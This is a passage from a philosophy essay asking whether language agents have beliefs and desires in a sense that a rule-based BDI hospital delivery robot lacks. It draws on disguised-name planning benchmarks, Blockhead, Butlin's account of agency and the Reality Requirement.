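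### Narrow minds

Most people will think Davidson is wrong to deny that dogs have beliefs, and Roskies gives reasons to agree with them. Davidson would not deny that a silent person has beliefs, and animals, like silent people, behave in ways that make sense. Studies have found, for instance, that animals' choices of where to feed are close to optimal. Such behaviour is evidence of beliefs, though not proof, just as a rash is evidence of Lyme disease although some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes.

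Roskies takes Davidson's strongest argument to be that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, which requires language. She considers several meanings of "concept of belief." For each one, research on children and animals makes at least one premise false. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning partway through, and then the conclusion does not follow. She concludes that Davidson has not shown that animals lack beliefs, but she does not claim to have shown that they have them.

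If animals have beliefs, a defender can't dismiss the robot just because its interests are few. Dennett describes a clam as believing there is danger about and keeping its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. A limpet or a clam probably deals with fewer kinds of event than OASIS did. Dennett also insists that a thermostat and a person differ in degree, though the difference is very great.

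*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to separate animals from simple machines that doesn't depend on how many topics a system can deal with. An animal that wants food looks for it in many ways, in response to different sights, sounds and smells, and no single chemical mechanism accounts for just those behaviours. When we say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some, we therefore identify something these behaviours really have in common, which a physiologist would miss. A thermostat presumably fails this test because one switch accounts for everything it does.

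The robot seems to fail as well. A single plan, `@give`, accounts for all its deliveries. Adding more plans for the same goal would help less than expected, because they would all share the trigger `+!deliver` as a common mechanism. This is awkward for premise 1, which treats stored goals as a reason to attribute desires, because the robot's explicit stored goal makes its behaviour easier to explain without mentioning desires. The same objection might apply to a language agent's goal sentence, but only weakly, because the sentence affects the agent's behaviour through a network that is harder to trace.

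The dog and the robot are thus narrow in different ways. The dog has few concepts, if any, but it can chase the cat round a corner, under a fence or up to the wrong tree. The robot has a handful of symbols and can use each in only one way. If we are willing to credit the dog with beliefs because it pursues its goal flexibly, then flexible pursuit is the important ability, and a system could have it while knowing about very little.

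### Whose knowledge it is

Language agents get most of their breadth from the LLM, and it is not obvious that the LLM's knowledge belongs to the agent. Andreas (2022) illustrates this difficulty with a toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 short documents, each written by one imaginary author, and trained a small neural network to continue them without labeling the documents by author.

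The trained network had no consistent view of its own, and about a third of the documents it produced matched each type of author. But it had learned to tell the authors apart. A simple statistical model could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through a new document. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for authors who believe A, 89% of the statements it produced came from A. He concludes that such a network is not an agent with beliefs, though it can easily be made to behave like one.

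He saw signs of the same thing in GPT-3, a much larger model of the time. The prompt described a woman named Pat watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt said Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that she expected them to fall at the same rate. When it said she had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that she expected the ball to land first and was wrong.

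The network can draw on the beliefs of many possible authors, while a language agent consists of that network and a few pages of text that select one of those authors. If Davidson's web of beliefs has to be the agent's own, it is hard to say how much of the LLM's knowledge counts as part of it. For example, Yuriko's claim that her neighbour Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations* came from the network, and a resident of Smallville had no reason to believe it. LLMs have improved greatly since 2022, and developers now train them to answer in a more consistent character, which makes it easier to treat the network's knowledge as one agent's. Memory files still matter because they supply what the agent takes to be true of Ben.

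Andreas claimed only that, in some contexts, language models have beliefs and goals in the same sense as a task-and-motion planner, which is software that works out what steps a robot should take and how it should move. Such planners belong to the older tradition of AI. Someone who accepts his comparison has no reason to treat a language agent's beliefs as different in kind from a planner's, even if the agent has many more of them.

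Bădică and colleagues (2025) also cite evidence that LLMs were weaker at some tasks than the range of topics they can discuss suggests. Without special prompting or extra components, LLMs had trouble working out other agents' intentions and needs when several agents had to coordinate in complicated situations. Other researchers they cite argue that developers often train LLMs as single agents that respond to users' requests, which can make them poor at tasks that depend on understanding what other agents believe and want. In a hospital, where staff must coordinate in complicated situations, a language agent could know a lot about allergies but misjudge what a nurse is about to do.

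A defender could still add breadth to premise 1 by requiring a system to be able to apply its stored states to events nobody foresaw and form new goals in response. This would exclude the robot and include at least some language agents. This requirement also has some connection with morality, because reasons to help people often arise in situations nobody thought to list, as when Ben fell.

But the programmers could keep adding plans. After ten years the robot might have 10,000 of them and handle falls, fires, floods and allergic reactions more reliably than any language agent. I doubt many people would call it a moral agent. They would more likely praise the programmers, who noticed these dangers and decided how the robot should respond to each.

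## Whether the stored words mean anything to the system

The program of the robot with 10,000 plans would contain many words, such as `fire`, `allergic` and `get_help`, and its programmers would know what each of them meant. A defender of the argument for language agents could say that the words would mean nothing to the robot itself. On this proposal, the meanings of a language agent's stored words guide what it does, while a BDI program only compares marks that mean something to people.

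In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked AI researchers' use of "wishful mnemonics", among other bad habits. Ireson-Paine, in an article for programmers, describes this as naming parts of a program after grand concepts such as "theorem" or "understand". A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND can easily come to believe that it understands something, although the computer would run it the same way under any other name. "Belief base" and the robot's `allergic` may be wishful names too.

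### The robot under other names

One way to test a wishful name is to take it away. Here is the robot's program again, with a meaningless code in place of every name except the two room numbers:

```
// Beliefs
p1(k1, 12).
p1(k2, 14).
p2(k2, k3).

// Goal
!p3(k3, k1).

// Plans
@q1
+!p3(X, Y)
   :  p1(Y, Z) & not p2(Y, X)
   <- a1(Z);
      a2(X, Y).

@q2
+!p3(X, Y)
   :  p2(Y, X)
   <- a3(X, Y).
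```

Suppose someone makes the same changes in the surrounding software, so that the pharmacy's computer sends `p3(k3, k2)` instead of `deliver(penicillin, ben)` and the motor software drives the robot to a room when it receives `a1`. Ben's order then triggers both plans, but the atom `p2(k2, k3)` rules out `@q1`, so the robot stays where it is and messages the pharmacist, as before. Ana still gets her penicillin, and Ben can still lie on the floor without help.

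This is easy to prove. Let ρ be the renaming, which gives each name a code of its own. Let bs be the belief base, and c the context of a plan with its variables filled in. Then

bs ⊨ c if and only if ρ(bs) ⊨ ρ(c)

because the interpreter checks only whether two symbols are the same. The same plans are therefore applicable in every cycle, and the robot does the same things. The exceptions are programs that treat names as text, for example by sorting them alphabetically.

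The word "allergic" contributes nothing to the robot's behaviour, but that doesn't show that the atom means nothing. `p2(k2, k3)` still enters the belief base because a clerk knows about Ben's allergy, and it still keeps penicillin away from him. If English speakers all agreed to say "glorp" instead of "allergic", they would still be talking about allergies. Lewis's theory also replaces the words "belief" and "desire" with variables, and the test is whether anything stands in the right relations. Anyone who thinks a state gets its meaning from its role should expect a consistent renaming to leave its meaning unchanged.

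The problem for the robot is that little remains of its program once the words are replaced with codes. A stranger who saw only the coded version could not tell whether it was about patients and drugs or machines and spare parts.

### A language agent's memory under other names

Now suppose a language agent controls the same robot, and we replace the medical words in its memory with codes. "Ben is allergic to penicillin" becomes "Ben is p2 to k3", and the record of his capsule becomes "A nurse gave Ben k4". Retrieval depends partly on wording, so this may change which records reach the LLM when the camera reports his fall. Even if they all do, the LLM can't infer that k4 is a type of k3, or that someone who is p2 to a drug may collapse after taking it. It would probably still send for help, because Ben is on the floor, but nothing would lead it to mention an allergic reaction. With the original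 words, it could make that connection using what it learned about them in training, although no stored record states it.

The two systems do differ, because a word in the language agent's memory brings in knowledge that nobody stored there, while the robot's names are labels that any other names could replace.

Renaming confuses the network only if it happens after training, though. If every training text had used "k3" for "penicillin", the network would have learned the same things about k3. A nurse whose hospital switched its charts to unexplained codes overnight would be just as confused, but that wouldn't show that the old words had meant nothing to her. So if renaming disrupts a system, the system must have learned something about the words, but the disruption doesn't show whether it learned what they mean.

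In a language agent, too, a stored sentence's ordinary meaning can differ from the role it plays. In their essay on safety, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote that a language agent's architecture enforces the functional roles of its beliefs and desires. One reader answered with an example based on BabyAGI, an early language agent built around a list of tasks. Someone could add a function that turns each task into its opposite before storing it, and turns it back before the LLM sees it. An agent with the task of writing a poem would then store "Do not write a poem" and still write the poem. One of the two philosophers replied that stored text need not have its ordinary meaning, as long as people can work out from the architecture how to translate it. In this agent the two reversals cancel out, so the stored sentence amounts to a plan to write the poem.

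The reply seems right, but it makes the file much less informative. The design around the sentence, rather than the sentence, now determines what the agent wants, as it does for the robot. Anyone who knows the design of the coded program can translate `p2` as "allergic". If content requires only that such a translation exists, then the robot's atoms have content too.

The LLM still differs in how it treats a sentence once it arrives. If the function that restores the tasks broke down, the LLM would receive "Do not write a poem" and very likely not write one, because it responds to the words as English. The robot's symbols have no ordinary meaning that could affect its behavior in this way, so a programmer could swap the names `allergic` and `room` throughout the program and the robot would behave the same.

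### Planning problems with disguised names

The closest experimental evidence comes from planning puzzles. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLMs on 600 problems from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about rearranging three to five coloured blocks on a table. The player can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. Each prompt stated the rules, a starting arrangement and a goal. The LLM had to return a list of moves, which a separate program checked.

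The researchers then gave the LLMs the same problems under misleading names. Picking up a block became "attack", unstacking one became "feast", and a block being on the table became "planet". Another version used random strings of letters and digits as names. The idea came from McDermott, who introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on the subject matter.

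Those programs were classical planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads from a formally described situation to a goal. A classical planner builds its plan from single actions, while a BDI program usually picks a plan from its library. But both only compare symbols, so renaming the symbols affects neither. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran a planner called Fast Downward on the 600 problems. They also tested newer LLMs, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (an LLM trained to write out long working before it answers). The table shows how many problems each system solved without a worked example in the prompt.

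| System | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem, and o1-preview took between 40 and 111 seconds. o1-preview was also given a more formal prompt with the random strings, so its fall from 317 to 224 may not be entirely due to the names. In the 2023 study, 39 of 50 people solved a problem with the ordinary names, but that test doesn't show how much "feast" and "planet" would have confused them.

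Later reasoning models lose much less when names are replaced. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) reports tests of models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each problem appears once with ordinary names and once with every name, including those of objects, replaced by a random string. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none with random strings. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. The best of the three classical planners solved 234 either way.

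Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognized the puzzle behind the random strings, but only for four of the eight kinds of puzzle. The number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 on those four and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognized. Because the loss was seven in each group, memory of familiar puzzles can't fully explain how well it did. It did need more reasoning, and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments).

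Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems a quarter at a time. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% with no names replaced, then 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5%, and 40% with all replaced. With 40 problems, the small differences between steps mean little, but the overall fall suggests that each familiar word helped somewhat.

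### Content or familiar patterns

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in 2023 that whatever success the LLMs had probably came from matching patterns, because reasoning should still work when the names change. Their strongest evidence came a year later, when GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems even with a key in the prompt matching each disguised name to the ordinary one. Someone who understood both the puzzle and the key could have translated the problem, solved it, and translated the answer back.

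The other reading is that the names mislead LLMs because the words mean something to them. A person asked to "feast" whenever she should unstack a block would also make mistakes, because she knows what feasting is. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits this reading in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, 300 four-block problems under 15 sets of substitute names. It solved 96% with the ordinary names and between 5% and 47% with the substitutes. It did worst when the substitutes suggested a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they were unrelated to one another.

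If the names were just noise to the LLM, it shouldn't matter whether they formed a story. But the pattern-matching reading can also explain why it did matter. Words about gardening occur together in millions of texts, so they would make the LLM more likely to produce typical sentences about gardening whether or not it knows what a garden is.

The scores alone are consistent with both readings, so the same study also looked inside the network. As QwQ-32B worked on a problem, the researchers recorded its internal activity at each name for a move, such as "attack" for picking up a block. Early on, this activity depended heavily on the substitute word. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, it became more similar across the sets of names, until the activity for "attack" in one set resembled the activity for whatever meant "pick up" in the others. The researchers then averaged these later patterns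 over all the sets and mixed them into the early stages of new attempts. The share of problems the LLM solved rose by up to about ten percentage points for some sets of names, though by less on average.

This is some evidence that QwQ-32B had worked out what the move was from its role in the puzzle, regardless of its name, but it is far from conclusive. Adding random patterns to the network's early layers also improved the results, apparently because they weakened the words' misleading associations. In another test, the model still did reasonably well when a single pattern stood in for all the moves.

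The result is also a problem for anyone who wants to use meaning to distinguish language agents from BDI programs. The robot has had states that get their content from their role, whatever they are called, since its programmer wrote `p2` or `allergic`. Fast Downward scored perfectly under every set of names, and no one takes that as a sign that the names meant something to it. So the puzzles measure how far a system relies on familiar words. A planner doesn't rely on them at all, and the best LLMs still do, though much less than earlier ones did.

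The best LLMs can solve the disguised puzzles with little help from the words because the prompt contains every rule. But in the case of Ben's fall, the agent's memory doesn't include the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin. If codes replaced the drug names, even an LLM that solved every disguised puzzle could not work this out. A language agent's words matter most when nobody has written down the rules, and the robot can do nothing in those cases.

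Better test scores probably won't settle whether this amounts to understanding the words. In a 2026 survey, Millière and a colleague argue that the dispute over whether language models have human-like capacities or only do shallow pattern matching stems from long-standing philosophical disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

### Derived and original meaning

A red traffic light means "stop" only because people treat it that way, so philosophers say it has derived meaning. Ana's thought that her arm hurts doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it. Philosophers call this kind of meaning original, or intrinsic.

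The robot's atoms have derived meaning at best. `allergic(ben, penicillin)` is about Ben because a programmer chose the symbols and a clerk uses them to record allergies. If a factory reused the program to track its machines, the same atom would be about a machine.

But the sentence "Ben is allergic to penicillin" in a language agent's memory also has derived meaning. Like a line in a nurse's notes, it means what it does because English speakers use the words that way, and it would mean the same if no LLM ever loaded the file. If beliefs must have original meaning, the stored sentence can't be the belief, and we should look for the belief in the activity inside the network as it processes the sentence.

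Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this activity does represent the world, because LLMs meet five conditions drawn from the leading theories of mental representation. The robot meets some of these conditions too.

- **Information:** a state must carry information about the world. The atom does, because clerks usually record an allergy only when a patient has one.
- **Causal power:** the state must affect behaviour, and deleting the atom changes who gets penicillin.
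- **Structure:** the representations must mirror what they represent. The robot's `room` atoms pair patients with rooms just as the hospital does, though this is a very simple likeness.
- **Reasoning:** the system must reason with its states in ways familiar from ordinary psychology. The robot does this only on the narrow reading of Fodor's similar condition.
- **Selection:** the states must come from a process that resembles evolution. Training an LLM, which keeps adjusting the network towards better predictions, arguably qualifies, but a programmer typing an atom does not.

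The two systems differ most sharply in selection, though it is less clear that selection gives an LLM the right kind of meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the first phase of training rewards plausible continuations of text, with no direct pressure towards truth. On a theory that ties meaning to selection, the network's states might therefore be about words, and only indirectly about patients.

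One could also reject the demand for original meaning. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that LLMs are complete linguistic and cognitive agents, and they include original meaning among eight things that sceptics say ChatGPT lacks. They also criticize what they call the "just an X" fallacy, in which a sceptic moves from a true description of how LLMs work, such as "autocomplete", to the claim that they are nothing more. A hundred-dollar bill, for example, is dyed linen and cotton, but it is still valuable. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who says that a BDI program just compares symbols, so a defender of language agents who uses it still needs some other reason to exclude the robot.

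### The lookup table

Bradley's objection to the architecture of language agents bears directly on where their meaning could be. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, he adapts the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine, often called Blockhead, that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of possible inputs. The machine would seem intelligent but have no intelligence.

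Park and colleagues treat the LLM as a black box that takes in text and returns text, so in principle one could replace it with a table that returned the same text for every prompt. The same sentences would enter the memory streams in Smallville, the software would retrieve them by the same scores, and Isabella would still hold her party. If the table understands nothing, then having stored sentences that play all the right roles isn't enough for belief.

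Nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ possible prompts that are n tokens long, and for 50,000 tokens and a short prompt of 100,

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The objection is about what would be sufficient for belief, so a counterexample only has to be possible in principle. The fact that the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms therefore doesn't answer it.

Someone who accepts Stalnaker's theory can say that the agent with the table has beliefs, since it has the right dispositions to act. The familiar problem is that the same theory implies that the robot has beliefs too.

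A more promising reply is that LLMs don't work like the table, and that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, can show this. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, although the game has far too many possible positions for the network to have memorized them all. The researchers then trained a simpler program to guess from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The program was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the network had apparently built something like a picture of the board.

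In Block's table, by contrast, each prompt has its own row, and the word "allergic" in one row has no connection with the same word in any other. The Othello network was small and trained on only one game, but its internal activity tracked something that the different lists of moves had in common. QwQ-32B's activity also tracked something shared, since its patterns for "attack" and for other names of the same move became similar.

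This is a good reason not to compare LLMs with Blockhead, but BDI programs aren't much like Blockhead either. The plan `@give` has variables for the drug and the patient, so it covers future patients and drugs not yet invented, and it uses every `allergic` atom in the same way. Anyone can confirm this by reading the program. If the only requirement is that the system isn't a giant table, the robot meets it more clearly than the LLM does.

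The reply also changes what counts as evidence for a language agent's beliefs and desires. Isabella's memory stream would still satisfy premise 1 if a table replaced the LLM. A defender who rejects the table has to add that the system must process the stored sentences in the right way. To support this for the vaccine agent, she would have to study the network, because the file that contains "Keep the vaccines usable" would look the same whether or not the agent processed it in the right way.

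## Learned competence and competence written in by a designer

A robot with 10,000 plans would earn its programmers praise because everything it did well would come from something they knew. Nobody wrote the language agent's response to Ben's fall. A defender of the argument could therefore say that the language agent learned its skill, while people wrote the BDI program's skill into it.

### Learning what works

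The philosopher Patrick Butlin has an account of agency that gives this difference a central place. An action has instrumental value if it helps to reach a goal, as taking the right corridor helps the robot to reach Ana. In the abstract of his paper *The agency in language agents*, on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, Butlin doubts that language agents are obviously agents at all, since they choose outputs by querying a language model. According to Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on his dispute with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, his test is whether a system can produce outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. A system has this sensitivity if

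- it modifies itself,
- it does so in response to information about its goals, and
- it thereby becomes more likely to produce outputs that serve those goals, through interactions of several steps.

Floridi and Sanders's adaptability test requires only that a system can change its own rules. Butlin also requires the change to help the system reach its goals. His test excludes an image classifier, which only learns to match outputs to inputs, and a system that improves once by luck. It also excludes any system whose success comes entirely from its designers' knowledge.

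The medicine-delivery robot's competence was written in by a designer. It reaches Ana because a programmer knew that one has to go to a patient's room before handing anything over. When a clerk records an allergy, the robot's behaviour changes, but the record is about the patient, not about whether the robot's methods work. If the same fire door blocked the robot every afternoon for ten years, it would drive up to the door on the last day just as it did on the first.

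Programs are harder to classify when their designers supplied the method but didn't know the answers. OASIS computed landing orders that no engineer had listed, and Fast Downward solved 600 block puzzles without a stored plan for any of them. Both probably still fail Butlin's test, because neither improves with practice. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which learn by trial and error from rewards meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which also search ahead, using a model of their surroundings, are capable of something one may reasonably call action for reasons. On this account, searching ahead adds to an agency that is already based on learning.

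### A robot that learns its way round

BDI programs can learn too. Sardina and Padgham, whose planning language let the thirsty agent buy water, later worked with colleagues on programs that learn when to use each plan. Such a program records whether a plan succeeded in each situation and trains a decision tree (a branching series of questions) to predict when the plan will succeed.

A simpler version will do for the hospital. Suppose the robot has two plans for reaching a patient's room, one by the corridor and one by the lift. For each plan it counts the attempts, n, and the successes, s, and estimates

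chance of success = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any attempts, both plans score 1/2. After two months, the corridor plan has succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts, so it scores 21/42, or 0.5. The lift plan has succeeded in 17 of 18 and scores 18/20, or 0.9. The robot normally picks the plan with the higher score and occasionally tries the other, so by now it usually takes the lift.

Nobody told the program that the cleaners shut the fire door every afternoon. It changed its own records in response to information about whether its deliveries were succeeding, and the change made success more likely. Each delivery also takes several steps. The program therefore meets Butlin's condition with two counters for each plan, so a defender can't use that condition to exclude BDI programs as a class.

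She could reply that this robot's agency covers very little. It learned which route to take, but the programmer wrote the rule about withholding penicillin from Ben, which matters far more morally. To learn that rule in the same way, the robot would have to give penicillin to allergic patients and record what happened, which no hospital would allow. A language agent can know about allergies without harming anyone, because it learned about them from text.

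### What language agents learned, and how

But that knowledge does not fit neatly into Butlin's scheme, because the agent's designers did not supply it and the agent did not learn it by trying things and noticing which helped patients. According to the abstract of another of Butlin's papers on PhilPeople, systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning, on examples of correct outputs, are not, although both learn to respond selectively to their inputs. The first phase of an LLM's training resembles supervised learning, because the network is trained to predict the next word of existing text. So the breadth that made the language agent so much more useful than the robot in room 14 comes largely from a kind of learning that, on Butlin's view, does not produce an agent.

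Sorbonne Université's slides report his verdicts on four kinds of system built on LLMs. A chatbot trained only to predict text is a borderline case. A chatbot also trained by reinforcement learning, such as ChatGPT, passes with a reservation, because its training rewarded replies to single prompts rather than the course of whole conversations. The Smallville agents pass because their memory, reflection and explicit goals let them learn systematically which outputs are useful. Reflexion, a language agent designed to evaluate its own attempts and use the results, passes without doubt.

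*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) also credits the Smallville agents with reflecting on their experience in a way that enables self-improvement. This is generous, because Park and colleagues measured how believable the characters were, and believability is not evidence that they got better at reaching their goals. Reflection led Klaus to choose Maria over Wolfgang for company, but it is hard to say what goal this served.

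Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is a better example. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, the developers gave Voyager the goal of discovering and accomplishing as many diverse things as possible. When it makes a new item, the software adds the instructions that worked to a skill library, and Voyager can then use each skill as a single step in making something more complicated. The skill library is close to a plan library that the system writes itself and extends only when a plan has worked.

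By 2026, developers also commonly train LLMs by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, where the reward may depend only on the final result. An early step is then reinforced for what it leads to, even though no developer knew which early steps would be useful. This removes the reservation about ChatGPT and gives such agents a stronger claim to be sensitive to instrumental value than anything in Smallville.

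But most of that learning ends before anyone uses the agent, which creates a difficulty for any test based on where a skill came from. Suppose an engineer copies the robot's learned scores, 0.5 and 0.9, into a second robot and switches its learning off. Another engineer, who knows the building well, types the same scores into a third robot that has never learned anything. The second and third robots now run identical programs. If inherited learning makes something an agent, only the second is one, even though the two behave identically. If an agent must be able to keep learning, neither robot qualifies, and a language agent with a fixed network can qualify only through its memory files. That makes it more like the robot with the counters, although a memory file can record much more than successes and failures.

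### Puppets and their makers

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have their own way of excluding things that owe their behaviour to someone else. They need one because their view otherwise risks implying that characters in novels have minds. They imagine a novelist who assigns complete beliefs and desires to her characters, then works out at every stage what each of them would do. This is a kind of simulation, and things in simulations can have states that play real roles, just as a stored number in a word processor determines the font size. To avoid crediting the characters with beliefs, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare them to a marionette. However complicated a marionette's behaviour is, the explanation of each movement depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement.

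Sorbonne Université's slides call the resulting condition the Reality Requirement. It states that X has mental states only if no Y meets both of these conditions:

1. Y is distinct from X.
2. The explanation for each of X's behaviours runs through Y's beliefs and desires about them.

The wording matters, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also want to exclude Microsoft. When Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers, and the explanation runs through her beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. But other people explain Microsoft's other actions, and no single employee explains them all. Let R(Y, b) mean that Y is distinct from X and that the explanation of behaviour b runs through Y's beliefs and desires about b. Then there are two versions of the requirement:

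- One puppeteer for everything: X has mental states → ¬∃Y ∀b R(Y, b)
- Possibly a different puppeteer for each behaviour: X has mental states → ¬∀b ∃Y R(Y, b)

Only the version that allows different puppeteers excludes Microsoft, unless Y can be the whole staff taken together.

Neither version clearly excludes the robot. The programmer, who had never heard of Ben, believed that the robot would withhold a drug from any patient with a recorded allergy to it, but she had no belief about this particular refusal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini refer to mental states "about that very behavior", which suggests that a general belief isn't enough. If so, the robot passes because no designer's beliefs about the specific output explain it, which is the same reason language agents are supposed to pass.

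Suppose general beliefs do count. The refusal to give Ben penicillin then has an explanation of the excluded kind. But the robot also leaves Ben on the floor, gives up on Ana at a shut door, and would deliver amoxicillin to Ben if someone ordered it. The programmer had no beliefs about these behaviours because she never thought of the situations. Since the requirement excludes only things whose *every* behaviour has an explanation of that kind, the robot meets it because of its bugs. A more careful programmer who had foreseen everything would have built a robot without mental states, and it is hard to believe that having a mind could depend on a programmer's oversight.

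A defender could repair this by changing "each" to "most". The robot's programmer had general beliefs that cover most of what the robot does, whereas a language agent's developers have few beliefs about how it will word a message or plan a day. The repaired requirement distinguishes the two systems, but it is more vulnerable to an objection from Bradley.

#### Bradley's dilemma

According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the vendor's summary of his paper, Bradley argues that the Reality Requirement is either false or threatens to exclude language agents as well. Cases of creation and simulation make it look false. If a god foresaw and willed everything that people do, or if we lived in a simulation whose operators planned each of our actions, the explanation of everything Ana does would include someone else's beliefs and desires about it. She would still believe that her arm hurts and want it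 to stop. Many religious people have thought that God ordains every human action, and they did not conclude that humans have no beliefs. Changing "each" to "most" makes things worse, because then even a god who planned only most of Ana's actions would deprive her of a mind.

On the other side of the dilemma, designers directly shape a language agent's initial beliefs and desires, which makes it resemble a character in a novel. Isabella held a party because the researchers gave her the intention to hold one. This alone is not decisive, since the researchers had no beliefs about whom she would invite or about Tom's muddled answer in the interview. But the LLM could also fill the novelist's role. At each step, the software prompts the LLM for what a character with Isabella's biography, plans and memories would do, which is very nearly the question a novelist asks about her characters. If the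 LLM has beliefs and desires about what Isabella does, then it controls her as a novelist controls a character.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can resist this, because they compare the LLM to the agent's cerebral cortex, and a person's cortex is not a separate person controlling them. They also doubt that LLMs on their own have stable enough desires to count as agents. But the comparison works best when each agent has its own LLM, and in Smallville the same LLM produced the behaviour of all 25 characters, much as one novelist writes every character in a novel.

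The requirement might be defensible if it excluded only things that someone else controls directly, one act at a time. The marionette and the novelist's characters would still lack minds, while people whose creator made them and left them to act could still have minds. But the robot would also pass, because its programmer does not control each of its acts.

### The man who turns on radios

Butlin agrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that the Smallville agents are agents, but disagrees with them about desire. According to Sorbonne Université's slides, he grants that language agents represent their goals, and thinks this brings them a step closer to desire than animals or ordinary reinforcement learning systems, whose goals are only implicit in the rewards they respond to. BDI programs represented their goals decades earlier, so the same should be true of them. But Butlin argues that representing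 a goal is not enough for desire.

His example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who in 1993 imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. In the slides' version, the man sees no value or advantage in turning radios on, and the state has no connection with his other concerns. But it combines with his beliefs to cause action, as a desire is supposed to. If he believes that a switch will turn on the radio, he presses it. Stalnaker's theory therefore implies that he wants the radios on. Intuitively, though, he has no reason to turn them on, and his state lacks something that a normal desire would include.

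The robot is in much the same position. The goal `deliver(penicillin, ana)` makes it set off for room 12, but the program doesn't record why it would be good for Ana to get penicillin or connect this goal with anything else.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention Quinn's case themselves when they discuss whether compulsive desires contribute to wellbeing. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes a bare disposition to act from genuine attraction, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. Acting from drug addiction or rote habit would not count. This looks useful to a defender, because a robot that follows ready-made plans without considering whether they help is much like a person acting from habit, while a language agent reasons about its plans.

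But suppose that Quinn's man reasons well. He buys a ladder to reach a radio on a high shelf, and befriends his neighbours so that they will let him into their kitchens. He is much better at turning on radios, but he still sees no point in it. His reasoning explains why he bought the ladder, but the goal it serves still lacks value.

#### What Butlin adds to goals

One of Butlin's two further conditions for desire is that the system use its goals in practical reasoning. This means that the process that selects its actions must count as succeeding or failing according to how well those actions serve its goals. The robot's interpreter is not subject to that standard, which is why it would follow even a delivery plan that led to the laundry. The version that learns its way round comes closer to meeting the condition, because failed deliveries count against a plan.

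For a language agent, the answer depends on what the LLM learned to do in training. Its original function is to predict text, and whether it also acquired the function of choosing actions that serve a stated goal is an open empirical question. Reinforcement learning on long tasks directly rewards such choices, so a 2026 agent can meet this condition more easily than a Smallville character running on GPT-3.5.

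The other condition is that a system must acquire and modify its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. In people, the same kinds of reward shape many desires at once, and frustration pushes us to revise desires that clash. New activities create some desires and let others fade, and we endorse or repress desires when we think about them. A woman who becomes a nurse because she wants to help people, and finds that she hates night shifts, will usually change some of what she wants.

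The Smallville agents don't meet this condition. The researchers gave each character its goals in a backstory, and reflection operates on memories and doesn't change those goals. The distinction between memories and goals isn't perfectly sharp, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that reflection also produces generalizations about a character's values. But the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated to his research describes a commitment he already had, without revising it in light of anything else he wants.

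BDI programs fail in the same way, because the interpreter's cycle has no step that compares one goal with another. If the pharmacy ordered penicillin for Ana and then ordered all penicillin returned, the robot could accept both orders without detecting the conflict. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have various mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, and that this belongs in an account of agency even if one thinks beliefs and goals are real internal states. His view implies that coherence matters for agency as well as for desire.

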